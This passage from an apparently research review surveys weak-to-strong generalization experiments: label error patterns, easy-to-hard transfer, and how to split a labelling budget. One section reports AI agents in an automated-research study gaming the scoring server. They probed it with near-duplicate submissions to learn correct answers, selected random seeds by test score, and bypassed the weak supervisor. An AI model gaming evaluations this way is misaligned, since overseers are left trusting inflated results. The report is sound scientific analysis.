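Burns and colleagues worry that their setup makes elicitation artificially easy because pretraining data contains a great deal of text by people who know the answers to the questions they test, a problem they call pretraining leakage. They consider it highly likely, for example, that science questions similar to those in SciQ, one of their datasets, are in the GPT-4 models' pretraining data in some form. A future model might know things that no human has written down, perhaps learned through reinforcement learning, and those might be harder to bring out.

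Leakage also limits how well a high PGR can rule out a human simulator. On a science question, a model that predicts what a well-informed person would write gives the same answer as a model that reports what is true. A student that beats its small supervisor has therefore avoided imitating it, but may still be imitating people.

To test weak supervision without leakage, the researchers used images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks that had learned to represent images through DINO, a method that uses no labels, so neither had been trained on images paired with their categories. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories. The researchers used those labels to train a linear probe on each student, then tested the probes on 10,000 other photographs.

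| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so leaked answers cannot fully explain weak-to-strong generalization. The stronger student was more accurate than the other, but it was still more than ten points below the accuracy it reached when trained on correct labels. It also recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels.

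The experiment is weaker evidence that weak labels can bring out knowledge that is hard to reach. Dogs and lorries look different, so a network that learns to represent photographs well will tend to separate them without being told to. A program's security may not be as obvious in the text that a language model learns to predict. The experiment also trained only a linear layer of each student, so the students may have been unable to represent AlexNet's mistakes, as in Charikar and colleagues' theorem.

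### Replications with open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. They used 25 datasets, made up of Burns and colleagues' language datasets and a few additions. On four of these, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all almost perfect, so there was no meaningful gap to measure. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21. EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default rather than naive fine-tuning, but they found that plain cross-entropy did about as well.

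Their attempts to improve on this mostly failed:

- They tried two rounds of having the student relabel its data for a fresh copy, which brought no consistent gain.
- They trained simple probes on the student's activations with the weak labels, and used the probes' predictions in place of the student's or as new training labels. Both did worse on many datasets.
- They dropped the examples where a probe disagreed most with the weak label, usually the top 10%. This also did worse than ordinary training.
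- They compared the confidence loss with plain cross-entropy. It did better on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135), which suggests that its losses were larger than its wins.

EleutherAI conclude that ordinary training on weak labels may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap to the ceiling comes from what correct labels teach the model, and better elicitation would not close it. But a few failed methods are weak evidence for this, and the probing result from Burns and colleagues counts against it, at least for larger models. EleutherAI also note that the confidence loss made little difference for models of this size in the original study, so their results don't contradict its large effect on GPT-4.

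*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also found positive PGRs with naive fine-tuning on three of the original datasets, SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA. The confidence loss gave inconsistent results. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, it recovered 61% of the gap on SciQ and 27% on CosmosQA, but on BoolQ the PGR was −11%, meaning the student did worse than GPT-2. The paper's own method, which relies on a classifier trained on questions from a separate dataset, had a higher PGR on all three datasets, but still only 15% on BoolQ.

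Students can also do worse than their supervisors under distribution shift, when the examples a model faces differ in kind from those it trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that this often happened with naive training. Their method uses several weak supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each. It gave more accurate supervisors more weight and beat other methods by over 30% on the shifted tasks. Such shifts are hard to avoid if people can label only easy cases and the developer wants to use the model on hard ones.

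### How much of the gain comes from the labels

Some students are so far ahead of their supervisors that they would have a high PGR without learning anything. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, therefore measure the gain from where the student started:

recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (student trained on correct labels − untrained student).

The experiments used multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. The teachers were the smallest OLMo2 model, with an accuracy of 43.1%, and the smallest Qwen3 model, with 52.6%. The table gives the results for naive training. The PGR column was calculated for this report from the published accuracies.

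| Student | Before training | With weak labels | With correct labels | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 85% | 48% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 97% | 87% |

OLMo2-13B would have a fairly high PGR of 83%, even though weak labels improved its existing performance by less than one point, while correct labels improved it by more than seven. Qwen3-14B gained almost as much from weak labels as from correct ones. So naive fine-tuning can work very well or hardly at all on the same kind of question, and PGR alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

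Uzunoğlu and colleagues improved the labels by discarding most of the doubtful ones. Their filter is a small neural network that uses the teacher's internal state just after it answers to estimate the probability that the answer is right. They trained the filter on one dataset with known answers and applied it to others without known answers. They trained each student on the labels with the highest estimated probabilities. OLMo2-13B reached 80.9% and Qwen3-14B 87.1%, about the same as with an equal number of correct labels. The difference between filtered and correct labels was not statistically significant for five of the eight students, and it favoured the filtered labels for one.

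By comparison, picking the answers to which the teacher gave the highest probability took OLMo2-13B only to 75.1%. This agrees with Burns and colleagues' finding that filtering by confidence does little once labels are reasonably good. The filter based on internal state seems to work better because a model's internal state contains better evidence of its mistakes than its stated probabilities do.

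With the Qwen3 teacher, 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. The result is therefore good evidence that a weak model can produce correct labels and that a modest number of them is enough, but not that a student can cope with wrong ones. The filter worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also can't be used on human supervisors, because nobody can read a person's internal state to find out which of their labels to discard.

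In mathematics, unfiltered labels from a very weak teacher improved a stronger student almost as much as correct labels did. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, solved only 4% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning on a different set of problems, with the teacher's answers as labels, raised an 8-billion-parameter student's AIME score from 18.9% to 26.0%, compared with 27.4% when the labels were correct. The small difference raises the question of how much of the improvement depended on the labels being right.

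### Methods found by automated researchers

The largest reported gain came from a search by AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an April 2026 study in which nine agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, looked for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer base model with 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two chat replies was better, much like the reward modelling task on which Burns and colleagues' students did badly.

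Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They could propose ideas, run experiments, share findings, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method scored 0.97, almost as good as training on correct labels.

Many of the methods rely on the strong model's own opinion to correct the weak labels. One, which scored 0.78, treats each label as unreliable testimony and applies Bayes's rule. It asks the untrained strong model which reply it prefers, estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on comparisons of that kind, and combines the two. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a probability of 0.8, the supervisor picks reply B, and the method estimates that the supervisor is right 60% of the time. The odds in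 favour of A are then

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.7,

or a probability of about 73%. The student trains on this corrected label instead of the supervisor's. If the strong model had given A a probability of only 0.52, the same calculation would leave A at about 42%, and the supervisor's choice would stand.

Another method, which scored 0.93, starts without labels. It searches the strong model's activations for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies are swapped. Such a direction separates good replies from bad ones but doesn't show which side is good, so the method picks the side that agrees with most of the weak labels, a choice that takes one bit of information. This step is the clearest case in these experiments of weak labels only selecting something the model already represents, although the method later uses the labels for a round of ordinary training too.

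A third approach keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels fit best with the strong model's representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label. It scored 0.75. This approach resembles Lang and colleagues' theory and would share its weakness. If the weak labels are consistently wrong for a group of similar examples, those examples have neighbours with the same wrong label and would pass the filter.

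The researchers then tested two of the methods on tasks that the agents had not used in their search. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code, which was about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's answers before training, which were much less accurate on code.

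A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure, produced a gain of only half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says that this trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post it used the Bayesian method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The post attributes the result to the starting signal. When the untrained model was asked to choose between two replies with a single letter, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels, as in the example with 0.52. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked in the wrong way, and they didn't try letting the model reason before it chose. The trial is therefore weak evidence that such methods fail on larger models, but it does show how much they depend on eliciting clear preferences from the strong model.

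### Choosing a method with the answers in hand

The agents trained students without correct labels, but they used scores that depend on correct labels to decide which methods to keep. They could submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, so the winning method's score is likely to be too high.

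If 100 methods all had a true PGR of 0.2, and chance varied each measured score with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best would score about 0.45 despite being no better than the rest. In an extreme case, an agent deliberately selected for chance differences like these. It trained models with many random seeds, which change only chance details such as the order of the examples, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle.

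An agent can also use the scores to find correct answers, by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and seeing which submission gets the higher PGR. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Others bypassed the supervisor: on mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and on code, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic disqualified the entries that relied on such tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

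Luck alone can't explain a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics, a task that played no part in the search. The best method evidently uses something real about how this student represents good and bad answers. But the study shows only that some method can get nearly everything out of this student with weak labels, and that a search guided by ground truth can find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' search for short programs had the same limitation.

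The other experiments also use correct answers somewhere. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train their filter on a dataset with known answers. EleutherAI argue that someone would always have to verify that a model has generalized as intended, and that this requires a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

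A developer whose task has no checkable answers could choose a method using tasks that have them, and hope that it carries over. The agents' methods are a small test of that strategy. It worked twice from chat to mathematics, worked once and did harm once from chat to code, and made no measurable difference from a 4-billion-parameter model to Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers recognized the failures only because they also had correct answers for the new tasks.

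## Experiments that change the pattern of label errors

In most weak-to-strong experiments the supervisor is a small model, and a better supervisor makes both fewer mistakes and different ones, so either change could be what helps the student. Burns and colleagues separated the two in an appendix to their study by giving students sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples.

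### Equally accurate labels

Their simplest experiment used science questions from SciQ. They ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on each question and recorded the numbers in its internal representation. Supervisors and students were both linear probes on these numbers. A supervisor could use only the first *k* numbers, while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest.

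They trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions with correct labels, then trained students on another 13,000 questions with labels of three kinds:

| Labels | Can the student predict the errors? | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor's answers | Yes | Little better than the supervisor's |
| Correct answers with random flips, equally accurate | No | Much higher than the labels' |
| Answers of a supervisor with 300 numbers, plus random flips | Only the supervisor's own errors | Close to that supervisor's before the flips |

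The first two rows repeat the earlier examples of systematic and independent errors with real questions. The third row is probably closest to a real labeller, who gets some kinds of question consistently wrong and also makes random mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time, and the researchers then flip one label in six at random, which lowers the labels' accuracy to 70%. A student trained on enough of these labels would get back to about 80%, because it can average out the flips, but it would keep the supervisor's own mistakes.

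The second experiment used full fine-tuning on several of the language datasets. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels with the same error rate as a particular weak model. They took the errors from:

- the weak model itself
- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples that the strong ceiling model got right with most confidence

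The PGR varied widely between these sets, even though the labels were equally accurate. Errors that were harder for the student to imitate generally led to better results with naive fine-tuning. When the errors came from the weak model, the student often improved at first and then began to learn them. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, it learned them much faster, presumably because prompt length is an easy pattern to pick up. When the errors were random flips, it often kept improving throughout training.

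In the third experiment, the researchers kept the weak model's labels, errors included, and made them very easy to copy. Every prompt now included a sentence giving the weak model's verdict on the answer, followed by "What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although some tasks still showed a real gain with the confidence loss.

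This is the most direct evidence that label accuracy doesn't determine the outcome, since the labels and questions stayed the same. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, the extra sentence makes it very easy for the model to be a simulator. No developer would print the label in the prompt, but a model that can predict its labeller very well is in a similar position because it can work out the label itself.

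Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically for students that learn a linear function under squared loss. In the simplest case, the student's error is the error it would have with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. They describe two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 6 if it can represent the larger component of the supervisor's error and 3 if it can't.

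They also show that a developer may be unable to tell which situation they are in. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. A supervisor gives the label 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and the student can use only *u* and *z*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. There are two possibilities for the truth:

- If the truth is ½*u* + *v*, the supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse than its supervisor.
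- If the truth is −½*u* − *v*, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student is better.

The inputs, labels and trained student are the same in both cases, so no number of additional weakly labeled examples would distinguish the two. Li and Cai prove that a limited number of correct labels can.

### Signs of copying in the main experiments

Students also copied mistakes in the main experiments, where the supervisors were small language models. A student's true accuracy usually rose until the end of training when it was not much larger than its supervisor. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had completed one epoch (a single pass through the training data). It had not yet seen any example twice, so it could hardly have memorized individual labels. This fits EleutherAI's description of overfitting to the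 supervisor.

To estimate how much this hurts performance, Burns and colleagues compared the final student with the same student at its most accurate point in training. Stopping at that point raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language datasets and about 5 points in reward modelling. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck, but they also leave out the effect of any mistakes the student had already copied by then.

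A developer needs correct labels to tell when the student's performance peaks and training should stop. With only weak labels, the developer can instead stop when the student agrees best with weak labels held out of training. On the language datasets, this was about 10 points worse than stopping at the true peak, so most of the benefit of early stopping depends on having correct labels.

Some theoretical work predicts the same rise and fall. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small nonlinear image network trained on labels from a linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can make it worse again. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and also recommends against training for too long. EleutherAI wrote that weak-to-strong generalization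 depends on the student not being too good at predicting its labels. Training works against this because it rewards the student for predicting those labels.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) discusses this overfitting in terms of AI deception and compares it to models misleading human evaluators. The comparison is misleading if taken literally, because a student can copy its supervisor's errors without meaning to deceive anyone.

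Burns and colleagues also measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors. For naively trained students, agreement was high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor gets 60 of 100 questions right and a student agrees with it on 75, the student must have repeated at least 15 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes, because at most 60 of their shared answers can be correct.

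A student can repeat a supervisor's mistake without copying it, because some questions are hard for both models. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a student trained on correct labels would still repeat some of the supervisor's mistakes by coincidence. Coincidence is less plausible in chess, where there are usually many bad moves in a position. The confidence loss reduced agreement between students and supervisors, mainly because students repeated fewer mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels.

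### Why larger students copied less

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors on language datasets, chess and reward modelling. This happened even though the researchers trained the students to imitate the supervisors and didn't stop training early. One might expect larger students to copy more errors, since they have more capacity to learn the supervisor's quirks.

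On yes-or-no questions, this partly restates the fact that larger students are more accurate, because a student can disagree with a wrong answer only by giving the right one. The result is still encouraging for cheap labels, since the extra capacity evidently went into correcting the supervisor rather than imitating it. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. They cite earlier studies in which a network trained on another's predictions matched them surprisingly poorly, even when it had the capacity to do better.

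Burns and colleagues warn that this trend may not hold when people provide the labels. Pretraining does little to teach a large model what a much smaller model would get wrong, but it does prepare the large model to predict people. They call this difference imitation saliency, and they list it and pretraining leakage as the two main ways in which their experiments may be too optimistic. If larger models are also better at predicting people, the trend could reverse, and larger students would copy human labellers more than smaller ones do. Their experiment with the label in the prompt gives a rough idea of how bad the extreme case would be.

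Similarity between supervisor and student may also matter because models with different knowledge can fill gaps in each other's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes this to explain how a student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% after training on labels from a supervisor that is 70% accurate. To test the explanation, the paper measures how similar the two models' answers are before training, for 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks. Li and Cai cite this work as evidence that gains depend on how well supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on accuracy.

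If the same is true of human supervisors, a language model may be a poor complement to them, because it learned much of what it knows from human writing and may share many of their misconceptions. A shared misconception would survive training even if the model ignored every wrong label.

### Mistakes made by people

Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having third graders supervise strong models. This would test imitation saliency directly, because the labels would contain human errors and researchers would still know the right answers. Most later experiments have kept a small model as the supervisor, but some related work has used real people's mistakes.

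*Transcendence* (2024) trained chess models only on games by human players up to a certain skill level. The models could outplay those players. The paper attributes this to an implicit majority vote. A model that always plays the move it assigns the highest probability is choosing the move that most of these players would favour in that position.

For example, suppose 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% divide evenly among five bad ones. Each bad move gets 12%, so the best move wins the vote even though most players got it wrong. But if that 60% all choose the same bad move, that move wins. The paper describes the improvement as the removal of diverse human errors, and it proves that a model can also surpass a single expert who makes mistakes uniformly at random. So people's errors can cancel out if different people make different ones. But if nearly every junior reviewer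 overlooks flaws that span two modules, hiring more of them won't help.

These chess models learned the game from the human moves themselves, unlike the students in the rest of this section. Their success therefore shows that averaging works, but not that the labels brought out something the models already knew.

Label noise that looks random in a large dataset may come from particular people. *REALM* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning ignores who wrote each label, so the model learns the errors of the least expert annotators. REALM instead gives each annotator an expertise level, the probability that their label is correct. This should help if some annotators are careless or poorly trained, but a single probability can't distinguish an annotator who makes random errors from an equally accurate one who makes systematic errors.

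*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides data for a more direct comparison. Its dataset, meant for training systems that detect when a language model has made something up, has clean labels and four noisy sets. The first noisy set comes from an automatic detector that is 74.9% accurate. The second picks annotators at random and uses all their labels that differ from the final verdict, which preserves the pattern in each person's errors. The third scatters dissenting human labels at random through the data, and the fourth flips labels. Annotators can be added until the noise reaches a chosen level, so researchers can compare individual annotators' consistent errors with random errors at the same accuracy.

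A supervisor could also make errors on purpose. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a misaligned weak model could pass its misalignment on to the strong one. The researchers did not investigate this because they had no dataset that people had labelled maliciously. Deliberate errors could be worse than a junior reviewer's, because a malicious labeller can choose a pattern that is easy to learn.

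### Correct labels for easy examples only

A developer could avoid all these errors by asking people to label only what they understand. Burns and colleagues treat poor performance on hard examples as a natural form of systematic error. They remove it by training only on easy examples with correct labels, and then rely on easy-to-hard generalization.

One experiment used chess puzzles, which have Elo ratings based on how often human players solve them. In the easiest condition, models were fine-tuned on puzzles rated 800 or below. This improved average accuracy over all puzzles, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or more. But on hard puzzles, defined as those rated 2,000 or above, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

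The rating is an imperfect measure of how hard a puzzle is for the models. It describes the difficulty of the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to give only the first move, and a puzzle that is easy for people may be hard for a model. Even so, the result is discouraging for the developer who wants to train on short programs and check long ones, because the labels were all correct and still didn't improve performance where the developer would need it.

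Results on the language datasets were better. Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably get it right, then varied the maximum difficulty while keeping the number of training examples fixed. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples, but large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Students also did very well when trained on the 30% or 50% of examples that GPT-4 ranked easiest. GPT-4's rankings may be noisy, though, so the easy set may have included some hard examples.

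Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, give the most optimistic account. They used science questions, general-knowledge trivia and mathematics problems, and mostly measured difficulty in human terms, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. They always tested on hard questions and calculated the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

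SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

An SGR of 100% means that easy examples worked as well as hard ones when both had correct labels. Its baseline is the strong model before training, as in the recovery measure that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use.

With eight or ten easy examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b had an SGR between 70% and 100% on all the human measures of difficulty. Fine-tuning the model on 160 examples gave similar results for most datasets. The SGR fell when the examples were far easier than the test questions. For college questions in science and mathematics, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

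These results fit the view that labels select something already in the model, since third-grade science questions can't have taught it college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples encourage the model to answer according to what it represents as true, which would work at any level of difficulty. They argue that the examples conveyed more than the format, because performance varied with the difficulty of the examples even with the same format. But they couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the pretraining data, in which case the easy examples may have brought out memorized answers.

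Hase and colleagues also compared training on easy and hard examples when the hard labels were wrong twice as often as the easy ones. On college-level questions, training on easy examples gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic for difficult subjects. The paper cites evidence that people with or working towards a doctorate can get up to 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong. The comparison may understate the advantage of easy labels, because it changes how many labels are wrong but not which ones. Experts' mistakes on hard questions are likely to follow patterns that a student model could learn.

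Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the optimistic conclusion. They estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each dataset. Their method, which comes from educational testing, assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question with difficulty β correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

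When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. Fitting this formula to all the results gives every question a difficulty score. Kordi and colleagues sorted six datasets into ten equal groups by this score, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Models improved most on question groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. As the gap widened, the improvement shrank, and eventually the models often did worse than before fine-tuning. For example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, did well on neighbouring groups but much worse on the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

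The two studies partly measure different things. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty have little to do with what is difficult for models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with their score for model difficulty at 0.49 on one mathematics dataset, but at −0.08 on another. So some of the college questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard may have been no harder for the model than the school questions.

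That isn't necessarily a flaw in the earlier study for a developer with human labellers, because how hard an example is for people determines which labels are likely to be wrong. Where a task is hard for people but easy for the model, correct labels on easy examples may be enough. Kordi and colleagues' results apply where the task is also hard for the model, which may then have no ready answer to elicit.

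Their choice of models also matters. Kordi and colleagues used models already post-trained to follow instructions, while Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model. Post-training may already have brought out most of what easy examples could elicit, in which case those examples could improve the models less and damage them more.

Easy labels may also be more useful for training a model to judge answers than for training one to produce them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), models that wrote solutions to mathematics problems did worse when the problems were harder or easier than those they had trained on. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary of the paper, reward models trained on easy problems could carry over to harder ones. A developer could use such a reward model to train a second model on problems that people can't mark. Transfer from easy to hard problems is plausible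 in mathematics, because checking a step of a hard solution may take much the same skill as checking a step of an easy one. It is less clear for security, where finding a flaw that spans two modules may take a kind of checking that short programs never require.

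## How a fixed budget is best split between cheap and good labels

If easy examples aren't enough, a developer needs labels for hard ones, which are expensive to label correctly. Most weak-to-strong experiments compare a student trained only on weak labels with one trained only on correct labels, but a developer with some money can buy both kinds. Mallen and Belrose measured which combination gives the most accurate model for a fixed sum.

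Mallen and Belrose used seven yes-or-no language datasets, mostly the same ones as Burns and colleagues. The weak labeller was Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was the base version of Llama-3 8B. A correct label cost $1 and a weak label $0.10. These prices are notional, because the problems they have in mind need labels that cost orders of magnitude more. The price of a weak label also leaves out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels that the weak labeller learned each task from.

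The student trained on the weak labels first and then on a separate set of correct ones. Each stage ended when performance on held-out labels (weak ones in the first stage) stopped improving. The held-out labels counted towards the budget.

### Three regimes

Averaged over five of the datasets, the best use of the money depended on how much there was:

- **$64 or less:** buy only weak labels.
- **$256 to $512:** buy a mixture.
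- **$1,024 or more:** buy only correct labels.

When the budget is very small, the developer can't buy enough labels of either kind to bring the student close to its best performance, and ten weak labels improve it more than one correct label. With a larger budget, the developer can buy enough weak labels for the student to learn nearly everything it can from them, and the next dollar is then better spent on a correct label. Once the developer can afford enough correct labels to train the student almost to its limit, weak labels add nothing.

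In the middle regime, the best split is the one where the last dollar buys the same improvement either way:

(gain from one more weak label) / $0.10 = (gain from one more correct label) / $1.

Mallen and Belrose also varied the price of weak labels. The table gives the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three datasets. The figures in brackets are the share of labels that were weak, not the share of money spent on them.

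| Budget | Weak labels at $0.50 | Weak labels at $0.10 | Weak labels at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 50% (none) | 60% (all) | 70% (all) |
| $65 | 56% (0.9) | 70% (all) | 74% (all) |
| $257 | 63% (0.9) | 77% (0.9) | 77% (0.9) |
| $1,025 | 80% (none) | 82% (0.3) | 82% (0.3) |
| $4,097 | 87% (none) | 87% (none) | 87% (none) |

A developer with a budget of $257 can spend $122 on about 1,220 weak labels at $0.10 each and $135 on 135 correct ones. With this mix, in which nine labels in ten are weak, the student reaches 77%.

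We can roughly estimate the alternatives' results from the other columns. Spending all $257 on correct labels can't have given more than 63%, the best result when weak labels cost $0.50, because that option was available then too. Spending it all on weak labels would have bought 2,570 of them and probably given no more than 74%, the best result for $65 when weak labels cost a cent and the developer could buy up to 6,500. So the mixture was at least 14 points better than correct labels alone, but perhaps only 3 points better than weak labels alone, and results varied by about 2 points between runs.

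At $1,025, the best mixture had 30% weak labels, which used about 4% of the budget. It beat correct labels alone by 2 points, again about the size of the variation between runs.

As the right-hand column shows, cutting the price of a weak label from ten cents to one helped at budgets of $17 and $65 but made no difference from $257 upwards. At $4,097, the best result used no weak labels, even though a thousand of them would have cost only $10. When a model with 4 billion parameters supplied better weak labels, using them alone worked better and mixing them with good labels mattered less.

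### Getting more from the same money

Mallen and Belrose's most useful addition was to put two weakly labelled examples in the prompt before each question, in both training and testing. With weak labels at $0.10 each, this raised accuracy from 70% to 75% on a budget of $65, from 82% to 84% on $1,025, and from 87% to 88% on $4,097. They think the examples make the task more salient to the model.

Label quality mattered a great deal for fine-tuning but little for the prompt, where weak labels worked about as well as correct ones. Burns and colleagues found that wrong labels in a prompt did harm, but in their experiment the model had no other labels to learn from. When fine-tuning follows, the prompt may only need to show what kind of task it is. Prompting alone gave 58% for $5, the best result at that price, but spending more didn't improve it.

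They also tried uncertainty sampling, which means buying correct labels for the questions where the student's predictions are least certain after the weak stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget but didn't help at the other budgets. It also makes training slower, because nobody can start on the correct labels until the weak stage is over.

Uncertainty sampling could also miss the most harmful errors. Suppose a student has learned from a junior reviewer that programs with flaws spanning two modules are secure. If the student is confident of this, the developer will never pay an expert to check those programs. For reinforcement learning, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes a way to choose which ground-truth labels to buy when they are expensive.

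The confidence loss, which had worked well for GPT-4, didn't improve accuracy at any budget when weak labels cost $0.10. That agrees with the small effect that Burns and colleagues, and later EleutherAI, found for models of this size.

### Larger models need fewer correct labels

Mallen and Belrose then compared models of different sizes on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but 256 were enough to bring out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so they couldn't find a budget small enough to make weak labels worthwhile.

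They call this weak evidence about size, and the GPT-4o-mini result is particularly hard to interpret. OpenAI had already post-trained the model to answer questions, so the ten labels may have added little. GPT-4o-mini also kept its existing output layer, whereas the Llama models had to learn a new one from the labels.

Studies of reinforcement learning point the same way. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems with known answers. Their results fit the formula

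log L = −*k*(N) · log D + E(N), where *k*(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, D is the number of training problems, N is the model's size and E(N) sets the error rate it starts from. Doubling the data multiplies the errors by 2^(−*k*), so a larger *k* means that each label reduces errors more. *k* rises with model size towards a limit, K_max, and reaches half of K_max at size N₀. The improvement slowed beyond 32 billion parameters, so we shouldn't expect the number of labels a model needs to keep falling at the same rate as models grow.

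Tan and colleagues also found that they could reuse each problem up to 25 times without a significant loss if the total amount of training stayed the same. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted. A developer can therefore get a lot of training out of a small set of correct labels. With weak labels, repetition could cause the overfitting to the supervisor that Burns and colleagues saw.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that when agents using tools over many steps were rewarded only for success, a model with 7 billion parameters learned quickly, while one with 1.5 billion struggled to make early progress.

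### Why easy elicitation favours good labels

In these experiments, easy elicitation was a reason to buy good labels, because the model needs few of them, though people often cite it as a reason to use cheap ones. If a correct label costs $960, as in the earlier estimate, 1,000 of them cost $960,000, and a developer whose model needs that many has good reason to look for something cheaper. If the model needs only ten, they cost $9,600, and training on labels that are 30% wrong to save that money would be odd.

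The developer could also spend the original $960,000 on ten labels. At $120 an hour, that pays for 800 hours of work on each program, enough for a team of experts to look for flaws that one reviewer with a day to work would miss.

Ten correct labels may still not be enough to separate a direct translator from a human simulator, since the two differ only on questions that the labeller would get wrong. If the labeller would get 10% of questions wrong, ten questions chosen at random will include none of these about 35% of the time. The developer would do better to look for them deliberately, but would need some idea of where the labeller goes wrong.

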